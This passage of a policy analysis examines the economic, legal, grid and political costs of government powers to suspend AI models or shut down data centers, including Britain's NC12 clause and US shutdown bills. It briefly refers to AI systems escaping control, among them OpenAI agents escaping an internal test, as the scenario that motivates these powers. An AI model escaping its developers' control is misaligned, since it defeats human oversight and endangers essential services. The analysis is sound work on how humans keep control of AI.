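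Ordinary outages of hosted models are common, but nobody has measured their cost well. Downdetector, a website where people report service problems, received 314,996 reports about Claude in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026). That count depends on how many people use Claude and how many of them report problems, and it does not measure how long users waited or what they lost.

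### Which substitutes would remain

A firm that loses one model can usually switch to an older model from the same provider or to a rival's. It may also be able to run an open model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, or give the work back to people. The number of remaining options depends on the scope of the suspension:

| Substitute | One model suspended | All AI chips in the country | Every data center in the country | Every data center worldwide |
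|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older or rival model hosted in the country | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Older or rival model hosted abroad | Works | Works | Works for chat, but many of the firm's own products are down | Fails |
| Large open model on the firm's own AI server | Works | Fails | Fails if the server room counts as a data center | Fails if the server room counts as a data center |
| Small open model on an office computer | Works | Works | Works | Works |
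| People | Works | Works | Works, but without many records | Works, but without many records |

Moving to an older model can be as easy as changing the model's name in a program, but a careful firm would test the replacement first. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 letters a day, and its usual model misreads 1 percent of them. If the replacement misreads 3 percent, staff will have another 200 mistakes to find every day. A hospital or bank might decide to keep the system off until it has finished testing.

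If one AI provider had to shut down, its rivals might not have enough capacity for all its customers. For example, if three providers of equal size served the whole market, the remaining two would each need to handle 50 percent more work. ICT Business links some of Claude's disruptions to surges in demand, so a sudden increase of this size could cause further outages.

A government that restricts one model may also restrict a rival's for the same reason. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners around the time of the Fable 5 suspension. Firms could still use the older GPT-5.5. In an emergency over an escaped AI system, officials might not know which developer's models were safe and could suspend several at once.

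Foreign models would remain available only if their host countries allowed it. Washington's June order, for example, cut off access to Fable 5 for users worldwide.

Downloaded models would be the hardest for a government to take away, but a firm needs a suitable computer to run them. At half a byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes and can run on a good desktop machine. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at the same size per weight, and usually requires a server with several AI chips. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that the suspension made local AI a serious subject for company boards, but that there was no mass switch to it. A firm that had not downloaded a model before a wide suspension might be unable to get one, because the websites that distribute models also run in data centers.

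People can take over from a hosted model, though they work more slowly, if they still know how to do the work. An insurer that started using a model to read letters last year could ask the staff who used to read them to do so again. After five years, many of those staff would have left, and the insurer would have to train others while the backlog grew.

### Losing AI tools for cyber defense

Security teams use AI models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers discover them. Mythos 5 was available mainly for this purpose. Its sudden withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), though no one has published a measure of the damage. The government allowed selected US organizations to use Mythos 5 again five days before the public regained access to Fable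 5. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for other partners, including some abroad.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, so the same loss could matter more now. Suspending hosted models would deprive many defenders of their best tools, but it would not stop attackers who had downloaded models onto their own machines.

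Defenders could still do some useful work without AI, such as installing updates and removing old passwords. But they would be slower at finding unknown flaws in large programs, the task a model like Mythos 5 helps with most.

A wider suspension would also protect some targets, since nobody can break into a server that is switched off. But attackers could spend a two-week suspension studying newly discovered flaws, and the danger would return when thousands of companies reconnected computers that had missed those two weeks of security updates.

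## Investment, public revenue and the power grid

A company whose data center is switched off loses its customers' payments but still has to pay for the building and the machines. Its lenders, its shareholders and the government that taxes it could lose money too. In the United States, data centers account for much of recent economic growth and use enough electricity that switching them all off at once could strain the grid.

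### How much data centers add to growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent, and Brown attributes the revision partly to spending on AI and software (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026).

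Such figures overstate what the investment adds to the American economy, because many of the chips and servers come from abroad. GDP includes investment but excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data center and $60 million of that pays for imported servers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million.

Subtracting imports greatly reduces AI's estimated contribution to US growth. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that investment in data centers, software and information equipment equaled 50.2 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. For the first quarter, Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to an annual growth rate of 2.1 percent, or about a third of it. That estimate already subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and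 parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without the subtraction, AI would have accounted for more than half of growth.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that investment in computers and software roughly equaled imports of computers and chips in the third quarter, so the two almost canceled out. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs workers in the United States.

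Some data center construction replaces other building. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that investment in other structures has fallen since the start of 2025 and that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers. If a suspension frightened investors into canceling new data centers, foreign chipmakers would bear part of the loss, and some builders could eventually work on other projects.

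Canada is also attracting large projects. In October 2026, the energy company EverWind announced a 95-megawatt data center in Nova Scotia that will cost $10 billion and run Anthropic's models from late 2027, according to *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind’s $10B Nova Scotia data centre* (McIntyre, 2026). The cost is roughly $10,000 per resident of the province, but well under 1 percent of Canada's annual output. The project will add even less to Canadian growth, because the AI chips will almost certainly be imported.

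### What happens to an operator

An example with invented figures shows how quickly a suspension could put an operator in difficulty. Suppose the operator has borrowed most of the $1 billion that its data center cost, and rents the site to an AI company:

| Each month | Normal | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million | $0 |
| Electricity | −$2 million | $0 |
| Staff, land and insurance | −$3 million | −$3 million |
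| Debt payments | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Left over | $5 million | −$13 million |

With $26 million in the bank, the operator could pay its bills for two months, but it might break its loan contract sooner. Lenders often require that a borrower's income after running costs stay above a set multiple of its debt payments, such as 1.2. In a normal quarter, this operator earns $45 million after running costs and pays $30 million on its debt, a ratio of 1.5. A one-week suspension would lower the ratio to about 1.36, but a one-month suspension would lower it to 0.9.

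The lender could then demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. It would probably prefer to renegotiate, since few buyers would want a data center that the government had switched off. If the loan contract measured the ratio over a full year, the operator would also have more time, because one bad month would lower the annual figure only to 1.35.

The operator's tenant may also be in a weak financial position. Anthropic has said that it does not yet have enough customers or revenue to keep pace with its spending commitments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic needs rapid growth to keep up spending* (2026). A developer in that position needs rapid growth or new money from investors, and a suspension could deprive it of both. If the developer then stopped paying rent, the operator's losses would continue after the servers restarted.

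Shares in technology companies would probably fall as soon as investors heard of the suspension. The drop would probably exceed the income the companies lost, because investors would fear another suspension. Many pension funds own these shares, and some lend to data centers. A worker with an individual retirement account would bear the loss directly. An employer that had promised a fixed pension might have to pay more into the fund.

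Lower share prices also lead people to spend less. In August 2026, the economist Menzie Chinn estimated that a fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 between June and December would keep real household wealth flat for the year. That would reduce GDP growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point, according to Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026). The estimate assumes that the fall lasts. If investors expected the servers back within days, prices might recover before people changed their spending.

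Governments would collect less tax on profits and on gains from selling shares. Local governments that tax buildings and computer equipment might lose little at first, because the tax depends on the property's value, not on whether the equipment is running. Their losses would come later if companies stopped replacing old servers or built elsewhere.

### Who would bear the loss

Many service contracts include a force majeure clause, which excuses a company that cannot keep its promises because of events outside its control. These clauses often list government orders. If the clause applied, a data center operator would not owe its customers damages, but it would still have to repay its lenders, because such clauses rarely excuse payments.

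The clause might not protect an operator that switched off its servers at a government's request, since nobody had forced it to. In the United States, a suspension would depend at first on voluntary cooperation, so a cautious operator could refuse to act until it received a written order. The clause might also fail to protect a developer whose own model had escaped, because customers could argue that the escape was within the developer's control.

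Customers would bear much of the loss either way. Cloud contracts commonly limit compensation to a credit on the customer's bill. A factory that pays $10,000 a week for computing might receive a credit for that amount after losing $1 million of production.

Ordinary business-interruption insurance usually pays only if something has physically damaged property. For this reason, many American courts rejected claims from businesses that closed during the pandemic. Britain's Supreme Court, however, ruled in 2021 that many policies with clauses on disease or official closures did cover pandemic losses. Cyber insurance can cover an outage without physical damage, but many policies exclude losses caused by government action. Insurers have good reason to keep that exclusion, because a national suspension would produce claims from all their customers at once.

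Data center operators could seek compensation from the government. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a temporary ban on using property doesn't automatically count as a taking. The Supreme Court established this in a 2002 case about a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe, and left courts to weigh each case on its facts. In 1952, it denied compensation to oil companies for depots in Manila that the US Army had destroyed during World War II to keep them from Japanese forces.

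These rulings would help a government that ordered a short suspension in a real emergency. They would not stop operators from demanding money from Congress, especially after a false alarm. Foreign owners might also bring claims under investment treaties. If the government promised in advance to compensate operators, they would be more willing to cooperate, but taxpayers would bear the loss.

### Reputation as a place to build

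The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 led Canadians to argue about whether data centers were a safe investment. An "off switch" was now an investment risk for provinces that had bet on data centers, according to *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026). Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, had just described his province's plan as a "digital refinery" that would turn natural gas into electricity, use the electricity for computing, and sell the resulting AI products worldwide over fiber-optic cables. After the order, investors could see that a decision in Washington might stop those sales even if Alberta's gas wells, power plants and servers were all working.

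Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few AI models to the risks that built up before the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). His government plans to spend $2 billion over five years on computing under Canadian control. But according to an article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, the country could still end up funding its own dependence on foreign companies, which control most of the data centers it uses.

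Construction in Canada continued, and EverWind named Anthropic as its client four months after the order. That is one project, however, and its planning may have begun before June. The order also came from a foreign government and affected two models. If Canada suspended data centers on its own territory, investors would have more reason to doubt Canada as a place to invest.

A small risk of suspension should not deter many investors on its own. If the operator in the example expected a 5 percent chance each year of a one-month suspension, it would lose an average of $900,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of what the site cost. Investors would demand much higher returns if they feared that a suspension could last a year or bankrupt the operator. They would have less reason to avoid a particular country if competing countries suspended their data centers at the same time.

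### Economic output and pollution

A suspension would also briefly reduce the harm that data centers do while they run. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimates the damage from the power plants that supply about 2,800 American data centers. It multiplies each site's electricity use by the average emissions of power plants in its region, then values each ton of carbon dioxide at about $190 and each premature death from air pollution at about $10 million.

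The estimated damage for 2025 was $24.6 billion, of which $20 billion was from greenhouse gases. The total falls to $9.9 billion if carbon is priced at $50 a ton, and rises to $33.6 billion if data centers use 75 percent of their capacity instead of the assumed 55 percent.

Muller compared this damage with the GDP of the data processing and hosting industry, which was $544 billion in 2024. Nationally, the damage was about 5 percent of the industry's output, but the share varied widely between states. In North Dakota, data centers caused $665 million of damage, more than five times the industry's output there of $121 million. California had 37 percent of the industry's output but only 2 percent of the damage. This may be partly because companies in California earn money from servers in other states, so the state figures are a poor guide to whether a particular data center is worthwhile.

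Nationally, the data center industry produces about $10 billion a week, and its pollution costs about $470 million a week. As a rough estimate, cleaner air and lower emissions would therefore offset about 5 percent of the direct loss from a suspension. The saving could be somewhat larger, because grid operators would probably turn down gas and coal plants first, and these pollute more than the average plant. But the total loss would also be larger, because the $10 billion leaves out knock-on losses.

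Muller assumed that AI accounts for 15 percent of data centers' energy use, which puts the damage from AI alone at $3.7 billion a year. If AI raised GDP by 0.5 percent, the damage would equal 2.4 percent of the gain. AI's share of energy use has probably grown since then, but the damage would still be small next to a gain of that size.

### How a sudden shutdown strains the grid

At every moment, power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. When many customers disconnect at once, generators meet less resistance and speed up, which raises the frequency of the current above its normal level, 60 hertz in North America. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause protective devices to disconnect more of the grid.

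A mild case of data centers disconnecting from the grid occurred on July 10, 2024, in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of them. The *Incident Review* by NERC, the organization that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, traces the event to a failed device that protects a power line from lightning. Automatic switches tried several times to reconnect the line, which caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. Controls at many data centers switched them to backup power after three drops in a minute and kept them there until staff reconnected them by hand.

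The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and most of it did not return for hours. Frequency reached 60.047 hertz and voltage rose as much as 7 percent above nominal. Neither increase was dangerous, but operators had to switch off equipment to lower the voltage. Demand from data centers in the same area fell by a similar amount in February 2025.

A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a cable came loose on another Northern Virginia line. Data centers using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid first. This raised the voltage, which caused others using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, its largest such loss. That was more than a fifth of demand in the area served by the local utility, Dominion, according to figures in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton,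 2026). The grid's frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers reconnected within half an hour.

In both events, data centers suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid, while batteries and generators could keep the servers running. A full suspension would remove far more demand. Muller's figures imply that American data centers used an average of about 29,000 megawatts in 2025, more than seven times the demand lost in July 2026. That demand is spread over several grids, but Northern Virginia's two main clusters alone can use up to about 6,400 megawatts.

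The strain on the grid depends mostly on how quickly the data centers shut down. If operators shut down all 29,000 megawatts evenly over ten hours, national demand would fall by 2,900 megawatts an hour, less than it often changes on a summer morning. An emergency over an escaped AI system might not allow ten hours, but even an extra half hour would help, because grid operators could turn down power stations before the servers stopped.

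NERC warns that large customers can also cause new problems when they restart if they reconnect to the grid too quickly. It advises grid companies to agree in advance on how fast these customers may reconnect. In July 2026, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit its first binding standards for data centers by the end of the year. According to PJM, these will not yet require data centers to stay connected through brief voltage drops. NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027.

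Utilities would also lose money. Data centers use about $650 million worth of electricity a week at the average commercial price. The loss would be smaller than that, because many data centers pay less than the average and utilities would save on fuel. Utilities would still have to pay for the lines and power stations they built to supply the data centers, and after a long suspension they might ask regulators to let them recover some of that cost from households.

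### The October 2026 power order

The US government already uses emergency orders to move data centers off the grid when electricity is short. On October 12, 2026, the energy secretary authorized PJM to require customers' backup generators to run as a last resort before or during the most serious level of power emergency. The order was in effect from October 13 to 16, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026). An earlier department order specifically named data centers.

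The US Department of Energy estimates that the country has more than 35,000 megawatts of unused backup generation. The department has used its emergency authority in response to 39 events since 2000, 23 of them related to weather, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Federal Power Act*. Grid operators therefore have a tested legal way to ask large customers to disconnect from the grid in an orderly manner, but data centers that disconnect keep their servers running on backup power.

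A sudden suspension would leave the grid with too much electricity, whereas the October order dealt with a possible shortage. During a heat wave, when power stations are struggling to meet demand, a gradual shutdown could make blackouts less likely. On a mild night, when demand is already low, operators would have fewer power stations to turn down.

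## Lobbying and the dispute over shutdown powers

Legislators in Britain and the United States have recently proposed laws that would let a government shut down data centers. The evidence that companies decide what happens to such laws is mixed. Cloud companies, AI developers and data center owners would lose money as soon as a suspension began, and they have lobbyists and regular access to ministers, so many people would expect them to block these laws. But technology companies' heavy political spending goes mostly to other subjects, and some AI developers have asked for tighter limits on themselves.

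### Where operators' influence comes from

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. One member of a small group may gain enough from a campaign to pay for it alone, while everyone in a large group can hope that somebody else will pay.

Suppose a shutdown law would cost data center operators £400 million, and one company would bear a quarter of this. A campaign costing £2 million has a 10 percent chance of defeating the law. The campaign is worth £10 million to that company (10 percent of £100 million), so the company will pay for it even if its rivals contribute nothing. Suppose also that the law would make 30 million households safer, and that each household values this at £50. A campaign for the law with the same chance of changing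 the outcome is worth £150 million to the households together but only £5 to each. No household would spend £2 million on it, although the public would gain more from the law than the operators would lose.

An operator has less reason to fight a power that it thinks the government will almost never use, and it may care more about this year's tax bill. Its incentive to fight it would rise sharply once a suspension looked likely, but by then it might have only hours to lobby. Many of the customers who would suffer knock-on losses are small firms, which would be as hard to organize as the households.

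The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that companies also gain influence from their control over investment. Voters judge governments partly by jobs and incomes, which depend on investment, and a government cannot force companies to invest. Lindblom later emphasized that this pressure works even if no company lobbies. Companies invest less when they expect lower profits, and ministers who foresee this avoid policies that would reduce investment.

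British ministers often mention this dependence. In June 2026, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan called the AI work that data centers make possible critical to economic growth, and listed planning and energy among the areas where the government was helping to get them built, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2026). An energy minister gave a similar answer a week later about delays in obtaining grid equipment, according to Parallel Parliament. When the government presented its cyber security bill to the House of Lords in July, it promised to make the country a safer and more attractive place for businesses, according to Westminster Brief.

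The threat to invest elsewhere has limits. An owner cannot move a finished data center, and a small chance of a short suspension would reduce its value only slightly. But a minister who wants a new site announced before the next election may not wait to find out whether the company is bluffing.

Operators also know which customers use each building and which have a working backup. Governments lack this information and need it to estimate what a suspension would cost. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology committee, told the Commons in June 2026 that she had spent seven years asking how dependent the government was on Amazon and Microsoft. No one tracks this across government. She asked how ministers could assess a threat they were not measuring (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

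A government in this position would have to ask the operators what a suspension would cost, and they have a reason to emphasize the highest plausible figure. Their estimate might still be right. Official estimates based on revenue leave out much of the harm to hospitals and welfare claimants, so a government that ignored the operators could underestimate the cost.

### What companies spend

American law requires organizations that lobby Congress or federal agencies to report their spending every quarter. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported spending more on lobbying in 2025 than any other technology company. OpenAI and Anthropic reported far less, but both spent more than in 2024.

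The AI industry spends money on elections through separate political committees. Leading the Future, whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates who want light national rules for AI instead of stricter state laws. Public First Action, which Anthropic has helped fund, supports candidates who want more safeguards. Meta has funded its own committees for state elections.

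| Organization | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $26 million | 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Anthropic | About $3 million | 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised | 2025 | Election campaigns |
| Meta's own committees | About $65 million committed | By February 2026 | State election campaigns |
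| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 | Election campaigns |

The election figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so the final totals were probably higher.

None of these sums measures spending against shutdown powers. A lobbying report lists the subjects and bills a company discussed with officials, but does not divide the money between them. Meta also lobbies on privacy, child safety and competition law. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety law, but that law deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports.

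Trade associations concentrate on the cost of building and running data centers. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has asked American states to exempt servers from sales tax and has argued before regulators about how much its members should pay for electricity. If this lobbying succeeds, it could still make a suspension harder, because cheaper construction leads to more data centers, and more firms and public services come to rely on them.

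Companies also lobby over how well their customers must prepare for a shutdown. Amazon's cloud company argued against making banks use several suppliers, telling the European Central Bank that the chance of its own failure was incredibly remote. Banks that rely on Amazon alone save money every year, but they would lose more if a government suspended its data centers.

Britain publishes even less about lobbying. Ministers list their meetings with companies and briefly describe the subject, and consultants who lobby for clients have to register. Neither record shows how much a company spent or what it asked for.

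### Britain's last-resort clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's rules for protecting essential services from cyberattacks and extends them to data centers. In spring 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12), which would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or the AI systems in them.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants stricter rules for AI, worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs signed the proposal, including seven from Labour and two Conservatives. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that Britain is not truly sovereign if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

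UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out three conditions for using the powers. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that all of them held:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a network or computer system that the bill protects.
2. An AI system that a data center uses or deploys caused this or contributed to it, whether or not the AI system was acting on its own.
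3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

These conditions are easier to meet during a cyberattack than after an early warning. If another government reported that an AI system had escaped and might soon reach Britain, the minister probably could not act until it had compromised a British system.

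NC12's definitions also leave a gap, because an AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to many people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a developer's internal test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might not qualify. Miotti told supporters that the amendment would also help if a company were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. On a literal reading, it would help only after that AI had become widely available and compromised something.

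NC12 would have required operators to have equipment that allowed them to comply with an order, maintain a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency drills. After a shutdown, a data center would have had to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before it could reopen. The drills could have given the government better information about costs, because operators would have had to find out what runs in a building to rehearse switching it off.

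Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have had to send Parliament a report explaining the decision and try to arrange a debate in each House as soon as possible. Seven days is long compared with the likely emergency, and a hospital might have been working on paper for all of that time before MPs were told why.

Under NC12, an operator that broke the rules on equipment, drills or reopening would have committed an offense, and the minister could then have closed its premises or turned off its systems. The operator could have asked the High Court to cancel or change those measures and to order compensation. An operator that obeyed the original shutdown order would have had no such right. It could have asked a court to review whether the order was lawful, but British courts rarely award damages in such cases. An operator that cooperated could therefore have had a weaker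 claim to compensation than one that did not.

The minister would not have had to show that a shutdown would do less harm than the AI system. Large-scale disruption to essential services counts as a catastrophe under NC12, and closing a large data center could itself cause such disruption. General principles of public law would still have required a rational decision, but the text contained no guidance on how to compare the two harms.

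In the June debate, Sobel told the Commons that almost all digital activity relies on data centers, and that having them in Britain allows the government to regulate them. That reliance gives the government good reason to want some control over data centers, but it also makes shutting them down expensive.

### Why the British government refused

At the start of September, members of the House of Lords asked for a similar power, which they described as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that regulators had no flexible way to switch off an out-of-control system, according to the news site Hronika.info. He and Baroness Kidron had also proposed adding the words "an AI product or service" to a definition in the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, to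 find out whether the bill covered AI services (UK Parliament).

Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Nina Lloyd (2026) of the Press Association. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The BBC concluded that the proposal could continue through Parliament but was unlikely to become law, according to the extract in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

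The government's argument is strong when the danger comes from a model on foreign servers. Britain could block access to the model, but criminals abroad could still use it to attack British hospitals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly told the BBC that switching off access would do little to protect a country from superintelligent AI built in the United States.

The Cabinet Office's published answer to NC12 is much weaker when the dangerous system is running in Britain. If an AI agent is attacking a water company from a data center near London, switching off that data center stops that copy, even if other copies exist abroad. NC12 was mainly about data centers on British soil, so the answer addressed only part of the proposal.

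Every country could also use the same argument to avoid acting. If Britain and France each do nothing because the system could run in the other, it keeps running in both. A joint request from several governments would weaken the argument, because each country's shutdown would then add to the others. In November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must urgently agree that humans will always control AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). If such an agreement called for a shutdown, the British government would need a legal power to carry out its share.

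The government did support some strong powers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), published a week before the rejection, contains a government proposal for "vendor-related directions". These would let a minister order an organization that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's product or to disable it, if this was necessary and proportionate for national security. The minister would not have to consult the supplier and could require the organization to keep the order secret.

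A minister could probably use this power to make a water company stop using a particular AI model. The minister might also be able to order a cloud company to disable another firm's model, although the text does not mention AI. But the power is meant for dealing with untrustworthy suppliers. It does not require the secure channels, drills and rules for reopening that an emergency shutdown would need.

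In October, the government went further and proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow after it had consulted industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described what appears to be the same clause in much broader terms, writing that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused.

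Smith objected that Parliament would have almost no time to examine the clause and that stricter rules could delay Britain's access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11 percent in the European Union. Such delays also weaken cyber defenders.

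No published evidence shows that data center operators persuaded the government to reject the shutdown power. ControlAI's campaign for the power is much better documented. The difference may be due to Britain's weak disclosure rules, or operators may have seen no need to campaign against a proposal that ministers already disliked. Lindblom's theory would explain the second possibility, but it is hard to test because ministers who want investment and ministers who doubt that a shutdown would work would both reject the power.

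One criticism in the technology press was that the proposal did too little. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, had told the Commons in June that about 55 percent of central government organizations keep more than 60 percent of their computing in the cloud, mostly with two American companies. A British shutdown power would not protect these organizations from a decision by the US government.

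### Shutdown bills in the United States

The clearest example of lobbying over a shutdown rule comes from California, where a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down any AI model that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would not have given the state a general power to use that capability. A late version required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

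OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks from AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz also objected. The bill contained many other duties and penalties, so the companies' letters do not show how much the shutdown rule mattered to them.

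In August 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticized the shutdown rule because she feared that programmers would not build on a downloadable model if its developer might have to switch it off. Wiener had already limited the rule in June to models under the developer's control. That limit partly addressed her concern, but it also exempted the copies that would be hardest to stop.

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after Wiener made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. Opponents had made similar arguments, which may have influenced him, but he could have reached the same view on his own.

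In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the federal government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency (Scroxton, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three broader proposals that were before Congress by early December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act, none of which has become law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

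A power to block a model is useful mainly before its release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, but a model could escape earlier, during testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice an escape sooner, though most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. To stop a system already running on rented servers, officials would also need authority over the companies that own those servers.

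### AI companies that ask for limits

Some AI companies want stricter rules, so the dispute is not simply between industry and government. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, Amodei proposed letting the government block risky training and having developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

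David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Rules can serve large companies when they cost every company about the same. If safety tests cost $10 million, a developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, but a rival with revenue of $50 million spends 20 percent. The small rival might give up, leaving the large developer with less competition.

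This criticism applies better to limits on training than to a suspension. A leading developer that has to delay its next model can keep selling its current one, and its rivals may have to wait too. If the government switches off running models, the developer with the most customers loses the most revenue. Self-interest could therefore lead the same company to support slower development and oppose a shutdown power.

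A company that supports pacing would not necessarily accept a suspension. Amodei opposes a general pause, and Anthropic objected to the June order against its own models. The employees' letter concerned future development, and its signers did not agree to switch off the existing models that brought in their employers' revenue.

Cloud companies and landlords have different interests from AI developers. A developer might welcome a shutdown of a rival's dangerous model. A data center's owner would lose rent regardless of whose model had escaped, and might face claims from tenants who had nothing to do with AI. Google and Microsoft develop AI and also own cloud regions, so their own divisions could disagree.

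### Public opposition to new data centers

Politicians might conclude from local protests that voters would welcome a suspension. In a 2025 poll by Heatmap, a news organization that covers energy, only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. The Australian Greens have called for a halt to construction until their country has laws on data centers' use of energy and water (*Greens call for Moratorium on Data Centre building*, 2026).

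Neighbors lose very little by opposing a new data center. They avoid the noise, construction traffic and possibly higher electricity bills, while their bank and doctor continue to use computers elsewhere. A suspension would take away services they already have, whereas the Greens' proposal would leave every existing data center running.

People also tend to value something more once they have it. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students. The typical owner wanted about $7 to sell a mug, but the typical student without one would pay only about $3. The comparison with data centers is loose, because few people feel that they own part of a data center. But the result suggests that a government would face more anger for removing a service than for failing to provide a new one.

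Opposition to new sites could make a later suspension either easier or harder. A country that builds fewer data centers may depend on them less. But if demand keeps growing, companies may put more services into each existing building, which would make it harder to shut one down without stopping something important.

### Does lobbying decide the outcome?

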